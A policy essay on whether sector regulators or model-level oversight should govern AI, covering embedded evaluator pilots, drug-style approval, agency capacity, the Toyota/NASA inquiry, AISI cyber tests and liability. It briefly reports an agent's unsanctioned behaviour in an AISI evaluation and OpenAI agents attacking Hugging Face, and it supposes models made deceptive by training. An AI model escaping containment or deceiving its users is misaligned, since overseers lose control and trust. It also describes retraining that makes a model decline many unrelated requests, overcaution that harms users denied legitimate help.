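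According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. As a result, readers could not check much of the assessment's reasoning. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the assessment's findings depended on them.

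OpenAI followed in November with pilots involving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, their task is to evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

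| Evaluator | Developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff in the company's offices with internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and records of earlier training runs | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |
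| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use within agreed limits | Apollo can explain publicly what limited its work |

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the four organisations are good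 choices but that the pilot falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish. That delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but a health regulator would want to know at once about a wrong dose in a product that hospitals already use.

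Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it. Transluce will document its working conditions under a standard called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1's employment check misses past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence an evaluation.

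These pilots show that developers can open training to outsiders. The assignments mostly concern deception, loss of control and the speed of AI research, and none covers wrong doses or leaked account numbers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditing is ready even for the risks the pilots cover, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An audit for the hospital or the bank would be easier in this respect, because auditors could check a dose against the correct one and an account number against customers' files.

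### Evidence of performance, as with drugs

Regulators often approve products without a full account of how they work. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, but researchers still do not agree on why it helps. A drug regulator wants evidence from trials that the benefits outweigh the harms. A health regulator could treat an AI medical assistant the same way and leave the developer to find out why it makes mistakes.

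*Certified Safe* (2024) calls this approach approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has approved it based on experiments on the product. The report recounts a disaster that led the United States to adopt it for drugs. In 1937 the company S.E. Massengill tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A laboratory that tested the product for toxicity found the poison, so a better test before sale would have prevented the deaths.

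The analogy is a good reply to the word "only" in premise 4, but it doesn't support relying on output tests alone. The 1938 law that followed the disaster required companies to submit evidence of safety and gave the FDA power to inspect drug factories. *Certified Safe* would also have a regulator act before the model is finished, by authorising the largest training runs in advance and monitoring them. The regulator and the developer would then agree on a list of requirements and an experiment for each. One requirement could be a limit of one wrong dose in 10,000, with the 30,000 questions as its experiment.

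Drugs are also easier to test than models. Once a trial has ended, the manufacturer goes on making the same compound, while a developer may update a model every few weeks. Patients in a trial take a fixed dose on a schedule, but doctors can phrase a request to an AI assistant however they like. Evidence about a model therefore goes out of date sooner and covers a smaller share of real use.

A factory inspector can check that a factory is making the drug that passed the trial without understanding why the drug works. The equivalent check on a model would require much less than an audit of training. A regulator could ask the developer for a log of every version it has supplied and confirm that the hospital is using the version that passed.

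## Whether agencies have the capacity

Premise 5 is that existing agencies lack the access and the skill to examine how a developer trained its model. An agency also needs legal authority, so that a company has to answer its questions, and independence, so that it can act on an answer that the company or a minister dislikes. Skilled staff also need the right equipment, since even an excellent engineer can't search trillions of words of training data on a laptop.

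A body can have some of these and lack others.

| Body | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US road-safety agency, 2010 | Power to investigate defects in any make of car | Enough experts in software and electronics |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Engineers who test frontier models before release | Power over developers |
| US bank supervisors, 2026 | Access to almost everything in a bank's files | A clear legal route to a developer's training data |
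| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Skilled staff with employee-like access | A legal right to be there |

In Britain, government policy separated the ability to test models from the power to act on the results. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of the country's approach to AI, recounts that the government told existing regulators to govern AI where people use it. In 2023 the government set up the AI Safety Institute to monitor risks, but it did not regulate how companies develop frontier models. The institute can therefore find that a model is dangerous but cannot order any change. A health regulator can take a product off the market, but it may have nobody who can test the model inside it.

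Independence is harder to measure. In February 2026, two British ministers wrote to 19 regulators asking them to "help enable safe adoption of AI in your sector" (UKTN, 2026). The ministers argued that adoption depends on public confidence in safety, so the aims of adoption and safety are often compatible. They conflict when a regulator finds a fault in a popular product and has to decide how strongly to warn the public.

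### Money and staff

Early spending shows which bodies governments chose to build up. In its February 2024 response on AI regulation, the UK government promised regulators a total of £10 million for AI skills and tools. The taskforce that became the AI Security Institute had received ten times as much the year before. The figures below are all initial commitments made more than two years ago, and do not measure the bodies' current capacity.

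| Body | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UK regulators, shared between them | £10 million | February 2024 |
| Taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute | £100 million | April 2023 |
| US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | Financial year 2024 |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff planned | May 2024 |

If £10 million were shared equally among 19 regulators, each would get about £526,000. That would pay for four specialists for one year, if each costs £130,000 a year with overheads. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million clearly insufficient, particularly compared with the leading developers' UK revenues.

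The American institute began with far fewer resources than the British one, although most of the leading developers are American. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and gave the new center the job of making voluntary agreements with developers. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three, but its planned staff of 140 included lawyers, economists and administrators, so the number who could audit a model would be much smaller.

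Total headcount is a poor way to compare these bodies with the FDA or the OCC, because an examiner who asks a bank about its AI policy counts the same as an engineer who can extract planted account numbers from a fine-tuned model. Experience is a better guide in the FDA's case. As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised many AI devices but, according to the US health department, none that used generative AI. Its reviewers therefore know a great deal about software that reads scans but much less about assistants that answer questions in prose.

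Assessments have found for years that many British regulators are poorly prepared for AI. The government's Office for AI commissioned *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) to investigate how ready regulators were and whether they wanted to share knowledge and pool resources. A study by the same research body, the Alan Turing Institute, found that most regulators were badly unprepared for AI, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. More recently, Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* describes the competition authority as particularly active, but finds that some other regulators have too little money and technical expertise to respond to AI meaningfully.

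Pay is one reason agencies may lack people with AI skills. In *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, Sanchez-Graells quotes the government's chief scientific adviser, who reported that the public sector has difficulty "attracting and retaining" such people in competition with private companies. A larger budget helps only if the agency is also allowed to pay more than ordinary civil service salaries.

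Some gaps in oversight have causes other than a lack of money. In January 2026, the Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not used its power to designate critical suppliers. The US credit union regulator lacks authority over suppliers, and hiring more engineers would not change that.

### Developers who stay away

In November 2026 four UK regulators raised the problem of access with ministers, telling them that some developers had not engaged with the regulators early. The Competition and Markets Authority, the FCA, the Information Commission and the communications regulator Ofcom made the point in a joint letter to the Chancellor and three other ministers. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the four cooperate, published the letter on 16 November (DRCF, 2026). It covers personal AI agents, which act on a consumer's behalf, for example by switching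 an energy contract or moving savings between accounts, and sets out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

When early contact is voluntary, a regulator hears mostly from companies that expect to pass review, and less from those that have something to hide or have not realised that the rules apply to them. Hiring more engineers would not solve this problem. An AI agent that moves savings could also reach thousands of customers before anyone at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had seen it in operation.

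A regulator with legal authority can give developers a reason to contact it. Eight days after the letter appeared, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in financial services. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company that calls itself a technology provider may still need the FCA's authorisation. The warning is a further exception to premise 3, that a sector regulator's powers stop at its own industry, because software companies may count as part of that industry. But a licence for the agent's maker doesn't oblige the developer of the underlying model to explain how it trained that model.

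### When the road-safety agency borrowed NASA

In 2009 and 2010, hundreds of American drivers complained that their Toyotas had sped up by themselves. Toyota recalled millions of cars because the accelerator pedal could stick or get trapped by a floor mat. Many people also suspected the electronics. In older cars, a cable connected the pedal to the throttle, which controls how much air reaches the engine. In newer ones, the pedal sent an electrical signal to a computer, which opened the throttle.

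The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had the power to investigate but could not settle the question, so in March 2010 it asked NASA for help. Nine NASA experts helped at first, according to Automotive Fleet. The report later listed 33 technical team members, including software engineers, electronics specialists and a research psychologist.

NASA had unrestricted access to the design of the throttle system, the engineers behind it and the source code. It also had six cars that NHTSA had bought from owners who had complained. The team did four main things:

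- It studied the complaints. Of 426,911 that NHTSA received about all makes between 2000 and 2010, experts classed 9,698 as unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those concerned Toyotas. Complaints rose after publicity, but there was no consistent rise when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle.
- It examined more than 280,000 lines of code, with automated tools that traced the paths by which the software might open the throttle.
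- It simulated faults on test benches and in the cars.
- It bombarded the cars with electromagnetic radiation well above certification levels. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

The engineers identified two ways in which the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle wide without leaving an error code. One was a software malfunction that the system's monitor did not detect, but they found nothing in the code that would trigger one. The other required two precise faults in the pedal sensors at the right moment, which together would look like a driver pressing the pedal. They found one of these faults in one car's pedal, a partial short circuit through a tiny whisker of tin. But if such faults were common, single faults should have led to error codes and repairs, and the warranty records showed no such pattern.

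An agency that relies on outside experts still has to report their findings accurately. NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the wide throttle openings drivers had described. It added that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing can show that software this complex has no errors. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was firmer. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, he announced that "the verdict is in" and that electronics were not to blame for Toyotas speeding up by themselves.

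The investigation also illustrates why inspectors may need to look inside a product when failures are very rare. Drivers reported unintended acceleration about once in 1.4 billion miles. Toyota had reported some 35 million miles of system tests between 2005 and 2010, which at that rate had only about a 2.5 per cent chance of producing a single incident. Reading the code was a way to look for a fault that road tests would almost certainly miss.

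Yet NASA's inspection was narrower than a training-level audit would be, because it covered the finished system but not the standards and processes Toyota had used to manage hazards during design. Full access also did not end the dispute. An engineer who examined the 2005 Camry's software for people suing Toyota later concluded that it contained bugs that could cause unintended acceleration. The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

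A committee of the National Academies then reviewed NHTSA's own abilities. In the Transportation Research Board's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), the committee considered the agency justified in closing the investigation. But it found it "troubling" that NHTSA could not answer questions about electronics convincingly without extensive help from NASA, especially as electronic throttles were simple and mature compared with what carmakers were developing. The committee expected faults in newer systems to be harder to trace, since many leave no physical evidence. NHTSA replied that it had already taken steps to strengthen its expertise in electronics, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *More Auto Oversight Needed After Toyota Sudden Acceleration Problems, Panel Says* (2012).

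### Borrowed experts

The Toyota case is good evidence against premise 5. Within a year, a sector agency with few software experts arranged for a manufacturer's source code to be inspected in detail. Automotive Fleet reported that the NASA and National Academies studies were expected to cost about $3 million in total, including the cars. An agency that can borrow engineers at that price does not need to employ them permanently.

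The committee partly agreed. It thought NHTSA could not realistically hire specialists in every relevant field, and recommended a standing panel of outside experts in software, electronics and human factors. It also assumed the agency would need enough skill of its own to detect defects, judge proposed repairs and decide when to call for help. A health regulator in the same position would have to recognise that a cluster of wrong doses might come from a model update before it could ask anyone to investigate.

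Borrowing expertise would be harder with foundation models. The NASA study took about eleven months from approval to publication, and a developer that updates its model every few weeks would have released many newer versions in that time. NASA was also independent of the car industry, whereas many people who understand how to train a frontier model work for a developer, and outside specialists may depend on developers for access or future work. An agency that borrows these experts may therefore lose some independence.

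A deeper difference is that nobody wrote a foundation model's weights line by line. People wrote Toyota's code to carry out functions they could describe, and its engineers could answer NASA's questions about it. The same access to a model developer's engineers and files would give inspectors the training data and the reward scheme, but perhaps no explanation of why the model wrote 50 milligrams instead of 5.

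### What examiners already know

Former Federal Reserve official Patrick Harker believes bank examiners already have the tools to oversee banks' AI. Examiners also have years of practice in judging how banks validate models. Much of this applies to an assistant that drafts letters, though the extent depends on the test.

| Task | Main expertise | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a model's answers about drug doses | Pharmacy | Health regulators |
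| Judge how a bank tests and monitors its assistant | Model validation | Bank examiners |
| Measure how well a model memorised planted account numbers | Machine learning | AI institutes, independent evaluators, some vendors |
| Find out what post-training rewarded | Machine learning, with access to the reward model | Developers, and outside assessors whom they admit |

The first two tasks need knowledge of medicine or banking, which an AI institute would have to borrow from the sector regulators. Premise 5 applies only to the last two tasks. A bank examiner can require the bank to have its vendor run the test with planted numbers, rather than run it herself, and then ask how many numbers the vendor planted, whether it repeated any of them, and who checked the result.

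That leaves her dependent on the vendor's honesty, and a bank supervisor with no machine-learning staff may not notice a badly designed test. One specialist shared among many examiners could review the tests, at far less cost than training every examiner.

### AI as an inspector's assistant

Regulators have begun to use generative AI. In June 2026 the DRCF (2026) described how its four regulators were adopting it to make their work more effective. NASA's engineers likewise relied on automated tools to trace paths through Toyota's code. A language model can read a vendor's 900-page technical file overnight and list where the test results do not match the claims, so that a small agency's few specialists can pursue the discrepancies.

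Software can also reduce the cost of the tests. The AI Security Institute offers an open-source tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise. If a model's answers about doses for adults were consistently right, a regulator could use this approach to ask mostly about doses for newborns.

Marking answers with AI is less straightforward. Suppose a model marks 30,000 dosing answers and passes them all. A pharmacist rechecks 600 at random, which takes ten hours at a minute each, and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 200, but the regulator wanted to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000. For the other 29,400 answers, the regulator is relying on the model's marking, and models tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Where a table of approved doses exists, checking the answers against it would be better.

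The assistants also need supervision. In autumn 2026 the AI Security Institute published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its routine cyber evaluations. On 1 October the institute described changes to the security of its tests and the work that remained. An agency that gives AI agents access to a bank's files or a developer's training records would need similar precautions, and few sector regulators have had reason to develop them.

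Even a perfect assistant would supply only skill. It would not give the FCA a right to access a developer's training data or persuade a reluctant company to come forward before launch.

### The UK institute's cyber tests

The strongest evidence that a public body can acquire the skill to test frontier models comes from Britain. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. On 1 December 2026 it published tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network had no deliberately planted way in, so a model had to find one for itself.

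| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

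The tests show that a government body can measure what a frontier model can do and can tell one model from another. They do not show that a member of the public could break into a real company with the released product, because the conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

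Testing was limited more by people than by money. At the median cost, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000, but Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to remain unbeaten for much longer, so the institute may soon need a harder one. A regulator that budgets for one test to last several years will probably need to replace it sooner.

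For a dosing test, the institute would need far more runs, and pharmacists to write and mark the questions. Twelve successes in twelve runs are enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78 per cent of the time under the same conditions. But showing that an assistant gives a wrong dose less than once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 correct answers in a row.

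Premise 5 is therefore too broad about skill, because at least one public body can test frontier models at a high level, and sector regulators could draw on its staff. The premise is much more accurate about access to training. In the Zero Energy tests, the institute had more access than an ordinary customer, since it could use a model before release and without its safeguards, but it still observed only how the models behaved. The tests did not require it to examine the models' training data or the rewards that shaped them, so the results cannot explain why GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The institute would need to ask OpenAI for its training records to explain the difference.

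## Whether to regulate uses or models

Even if all five premises were true, it wouldn't follow that oversight by sector regulators alone cannot work. The premises describe where failures begin and how to detect them, while the conclusion is about preventing harm. Salmonella often gets into chicken on the farm, and a cook can't see it, but cooking the chicken properly still protects the diner. Similarly, a pharmacist who checks every dose can protect a child from an error that began in a model's training.

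The argument therefore works only if preventing the harm requires correcting the model, a premise most supporters of use-based regulation reject. They want rules about what people do with a model, such as requiring hospitals to check doses. Supporters of model-based regulation want rules for the model and its developer that apply however customers use it, such as requiring tests before release. Few people on either side want only one kind of rule, and existing laws contain both.

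### Harm depends on context

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that it usually makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email may say only that a project is due and that the details are attached. The model that writes it has no access to the attachment, so the only sure way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all. They would put the main defences elsewhere, for example in software that scans incoming mail.

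Drug doses also depend on context. Fifty milligrams may be right for an adult and dangerous for a newborn, so a model needs the patient's age to distinguish the two cases.

But the essay is mainly about deliberate misuse. It excludes people's reliance on flawed medical advice, and says that studying models makes sense for understanding that problem. It also treats the output of memorised copyrighted text as one of a few exceptions to its rule. A leaked letter only partly resembles that exception, because an account number is harmless in a letter to the account's owner. So this well-known argument for looking beyond the model gives little support to use-based rules for the two failures discussed here.

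Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting around it, and that ruling out either kind in advance is unhelpful. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, identify a type of fault that use-based rules handle badly. If training has made a model deceptive, its users are unlikely to notice, and they may be the ones it deceives. If a model recommends a wrong dose, the error is easier to deal with, because a pharmacist can often recognise it without knowing anything about the model.

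### How much caution to require

A health regulator knows more than a general AI agency about which errors patients can tolerate. A rule on the model would also apply to people who never ask about medicine. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, 2,000 of them about drug doses. To prevent wrong doses, an overseer makes the developer train the model to be more cautious, and the model then declines 5 per cent of requests of every kind. That is 50,000 requests a day, of which 49,900 have nothing to do with doses.

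Curl and Rozenshtein argue in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) that a rule becomes blunter the further it applies from the eventual use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that developers cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use a model, so a law that made developers responsible for the risks of each setting would require something they cannot do.

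However, a rule on models does not have to set one level of caution for everyone. An overseer could require the developer to publish how often the model guesses, or to let each customer choose how confident the model must be before it answers.

Rules about use can be blunt too. *AI as Normal Technology* warns against labelling a whole field such as insurance "high-risk", because one insurer may use AI both to decide claims and to read scanned forms. Rules about use also cover far more organisations than rules about models. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that, under a bill Texas considered in 2025, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement.

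### Making the hospital pay

Liability can give a hospital a reason to prevent errors even when no regulator is watching. Suppose a program that checks doses costs £20,000 a year. Without it, the assistant would injure one patient every 20 years on average, and each injury would lead to £1 million in damages. The expected damages are £50,000 a year, so a hospital that has to pay them will buy the program. It will also prefer a vendor whose assistant makes fewer mistakes, and the vendor will want a better model from the developer.

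This incentive depends on whether patients can prove their cases. If only one injured patient in five can show that the assistant was at fault, the hospital's expected damages drop to £10,000 a year, and the program costs more than it saves. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (2026), which analyses AI that acts as a doctor, finds that liability works as intended if medical records separate the AI's errors from the natural course of the disease and from patients' failure to follow advice. A health regulator could help by requiring hospitals to keep such records.

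Making a hospital pay for a fault it couldn't have known about seems unfair. In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2023) propose that hospitals should be broadly liable for negligent injuries involving medical AI, but only if they have the information they need to adapt and monitor it. If a developer keeps that information secret, the liability should move to the developer. Secrecy would then cost developers money, so some might disclose more without an overseer ordering them to.

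The limits of liability matter more as the harm gets larger. Curl and Rozenshtein note that liability works best when whoever is at fault can afford to pay. A hospital can usually insure itself against one injured child, but no vendor could compensate a whole country for a failure of its power grid.

### One repair for every industry

The economic case for regulating models is that a developer can fix a fault once for everybody. Suppose 400 products use the same model, and each vendor would have to spend £50,000 on its own safeguard against guessing, or £20 million in total. If the developer could retrain the model for £2 million, retraining would be cheaper whenever more than 40 products used it.

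Having the developer repair a model saves money only if the repair makes safeguards by the model's users unnecessary. If retraining removes nine errors in ten, the maker of a recipe app may need nothing more, but a hospital will still want to check doses. The cost of retraining then comes on top of the cost of the hospital's checks, in the hope of fewer errors, and the retraining doesn't replace the health regulator's work.

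Regulating developers has a clearer advantage against large-scale, deliberate misuse. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds a day. If the law regulates only uses, the police must pursue each fraud separately, while the developer has little or no duty to prevent the next one. Ball expects the police and courts to remain the main defence against crimes committed with AI, but thinks it unjust for taxpayers to bear the whole cost.

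Supporters of model-based rules also argue that agencies overseeing how models are used can't see what the developer knows. The approval scheme in *Certified Safe* would address this. It is based on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft types, in which the manufacturer has to show that its design is safe. The regulator wouldn't have to find faults itself, because a developer that couldn't produce evidence of safety couldn't sell the model.

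But poor access is also a reason to give existing agencies more access. A legislature could let the health regulator demand a developer's test results on drug doses without creating a new body. However, if 20 agencies used such a power, a developer might have to answer the same questions 20 times.

### Dangers that belong to no industry

Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for regulating frontier models themselves. Dangerous abilities can emerge in training without the developer expecting or noticing them. After release, it is hard to stop people from misusing a model. Models can also spread quickly if someone steals them or the developer publishes them, and nobody can recall the copies. Developers also offer their models to customers in every sector at once, so no single agency is responsible for a dangerous ability.

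The proposal by Anderljung and colleagues leaves out specialised models, even dangerous ones. Researchers once used a narrow drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues think more targeted rules may suit such a system better. They also describe frontier regulation as one part of a wider set of policies, so they aren't arguing that sector regulators should give up their work.

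Some models cause harm before anyone outside the developer has used them. One example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which LawAI (2026) lists among several recent failures to contain AI agents. Rules for hospitals or banks could not have applied, since there was no product or customer.

*Certified Safe* proposes starting oversight before training and considers this manageable because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. According to Open Magazine's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also compared frontier models to aeroplanes and written that their release should depend on technical tests and audits.

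Engineers broadly agree on what an airliner must do to be safe, but nobody has a complete list of requirements for a model that people can use for almost anything, or reliable tests to show that a model meets them. *Certified Safe* partly acknowledges this weakness in the comparison with aircraft. A developer could also evade the rules by using an unapproved model inside the company.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan object to heavy restrictions on releasing models because these act on harm that hasn't happened and burden companies that wouldn't be directly responsible for it. The restrictions may also provide little delay, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. The essay instead recommends resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover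 from harm. When computer worms spread across the early internet, companies improved their software, repaired flaws faster and paid people to report them, and governments didn't restrict access to computers.

The same essay concedes that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run, because schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. It regards voluntary evaluation before release as a mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. It also admits that resilience requires many public bodies to work together, which the US federal government has not been good at. A policy that depends on thousands of hospitals and schools improving their security may take effect too late, even if it is the right one.

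### What counts as "the model"

Ball wants oversight of frontier developers but thinks the model is the wrong thing to regulate. Developers adjust their models almost every week, and future models may keep learning while people use them. A regulator would never finish its reviews if every adjustment counted as a new model, but if none did, a model could change a great deal after it was approved.

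Deciding which models to cover is also difficult. Lawmakers have often based this on the amount of computation used in training, with a common threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it almost certainly fell below that threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold will eventually cover ordinary models from small firms.

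Testing models one at a time can miss dangers that arise when two are used together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test on its own, but together they could help someone make a weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general AI. The rules could then cover a company's security and internal use of AI as well as its products.

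These are good objections to rules that treat each model as a separate product, but they don't support leaving everything to sector regulators, because a body that supervises the whole company would still oversee its models.

Ball also worries that a single, powerful government regulator would be an easy target for lobbying. Lawyers, teachers, doctors and many others whose income is threatened by AI could all press it for obstacles, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review the output. Ball would prefer several private bodies, authorised by government, to compete in overseeing developers. But the same worry applies to sector agencies, perhaps more strongly, because groups such as doctors' organisations already have contacts at the regulators for their sectors.

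### A tool with many functions

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare a foundation model to a Swiss army knife. Airlines keep knives out of the cabin, hospitals count surgical instruments so that none stays inside a patient, and youth camps set age limits. No single rule about blades could do all of this. A foundation model has far more uses than a knife, many unknown at release, and Coglianese and Crum conclude that neither one law nor one regulator will be enough.

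They reach this conclusion by considering what each type of rule requires. A rule on how developers must build a model requires the regulator to foresee problems that often surprise the developers. A performance standard, which sets a result and leaves the method open, requires a result that someone can define and measure. Suppose a restaurant uses a model to take orders, and a standard limits how many it may get wrong. If the restaurant later lets the model answer questions about life-threatening allergies, the standard will not protect customers from wrong answers.

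Performance standards can work when a general model has one narrow job, such as giving medical advice, which Coglianese and Crum mention as an example. A health regulator could limit a hospital's AI assistant to one wrong dose in 10,000 without anyone defining what makes the underlying model safe for all its other uses.

For the wider risks, they favour management-based regulation. The law would require a company to write a plan for finding and controlling its model's risks, carry it out, keep records and revise the plan as problems appear. Auditors would check the work. This approach uses what the developer knows and doesn't require the regulator to predict every use.

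The obvious objection to management rules is that a company can have an excellent plan and still produce a bad model. A developer might document its work on hallucination in detail while its model still makes up drug doses. Coglianese and Crum accept that companies' efforts may slacken unless regulators monitor them constantly, which takes money and talented staff. Management rules would therefore need to be combined with tests of how models actually perform, and testing doses requires medical knowledge.

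### Three cases

The two views can be compared using a principle from accident law, that responsibility should fall on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. It also matters who would notice the harm first, because that person can raise the alarm. The table applies both questions to the wrong dose, the leaked account number and a dangerous ability that belongs to no industry, such as breaking into company networks. The leak has two rows because the answers depend on when the model memorised the number.

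| Case | Who could prevent the harm most cheaply | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose from a hospital's assistant | The vendor or the hospital | A pharmacist or nurse |
| Account number memorised in fine-tuning | The vendor | A clerk at the bank |
| Account number memorised in pretraining | The developer | Possibly nobody |
| Ability to break into company networks | The developer, while it controls access | The developer or an outside evaluator |

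Curl and Rozenshtein discuss a case in which a person relies on plausible but false medical information from a model. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the company that deployed it could have added warnings, and the user could have checked the information. Curl and Rozenshtein think the developer and the deployer are the most likely candidates for preventing hallucinations, but they expect people to disagree about which could do so more cheaply.

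For a common drug, the hospital deploying a model is better placed than the developer to prevent dosing errors. A program can compare each dose with the patient's weight and a table of safe limits, and it will catch a tenfold overdose from any model. The program also keeps working after the developer updates the model. For a rare drug that is missing from the table, training the model better may be cheaper than asking a pharmacist to research every answer. In both cases, hospital staff have a chance to catch the mistake before the patient takes the medicine, and the health regulator can make sure they check.

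When a parent asks a general chatbot for medical advice about a child, nobody else checks the answer, so the developer is the only company that could prevent an error. But the developer also runs the chatbot, so a rule about medical advice from consumer products could apply to the company without regulating the underlying model.

If a client's account number appears in a draft because it was in the letters used for fine-tuning, the vendor could have replaced it before training with little effort. The financial regulator can require the bank to demand this in its contract with the vendor, and to check the account numbers in drafts itself. A clerk may notice the wrong number in a draft, but the client it belongs to may never find out.

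If the number came from pretraining, the developer is better placed to prevent the leak. It can filter such numbers once, before training, whereas otherwise every company that uses the model would need its own check. If a stranger obtains the number through a chatbot, no clerk will see it happen, and the stranger has no reason to report it. An overseer could require developers to filter personal data and search for particular records on request. This is a reasonable but modest case for a model-level overseer, since no leak at a financial firm is known to have happened this way.

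When a criminal uses a model to break into networks, the criminal is in a sense the least-cost avoider, because not attacking takes no money or effort. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that responsibility for deliberate misuse may belong with the user. They also note that courts need a defendant they can identify and reach, which rules out an anonymous criminal abroad. That leaves the developer and the possible victims. If 50,000 hospitals, schools and small firms have weak networks, each would have to find and repair its own flaws, while the developer can limit who uses the model and watch for suspicious requests.

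Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training can make a model refuse every harmful request, but they consider monitoring much easier. A developer can detect an attack from several hundred requests for help with code from the same account, even if any one of them could be innocent. Once anyone can download the model, the developer can no longer monitor requests this way, and the victims' own defences matter most.

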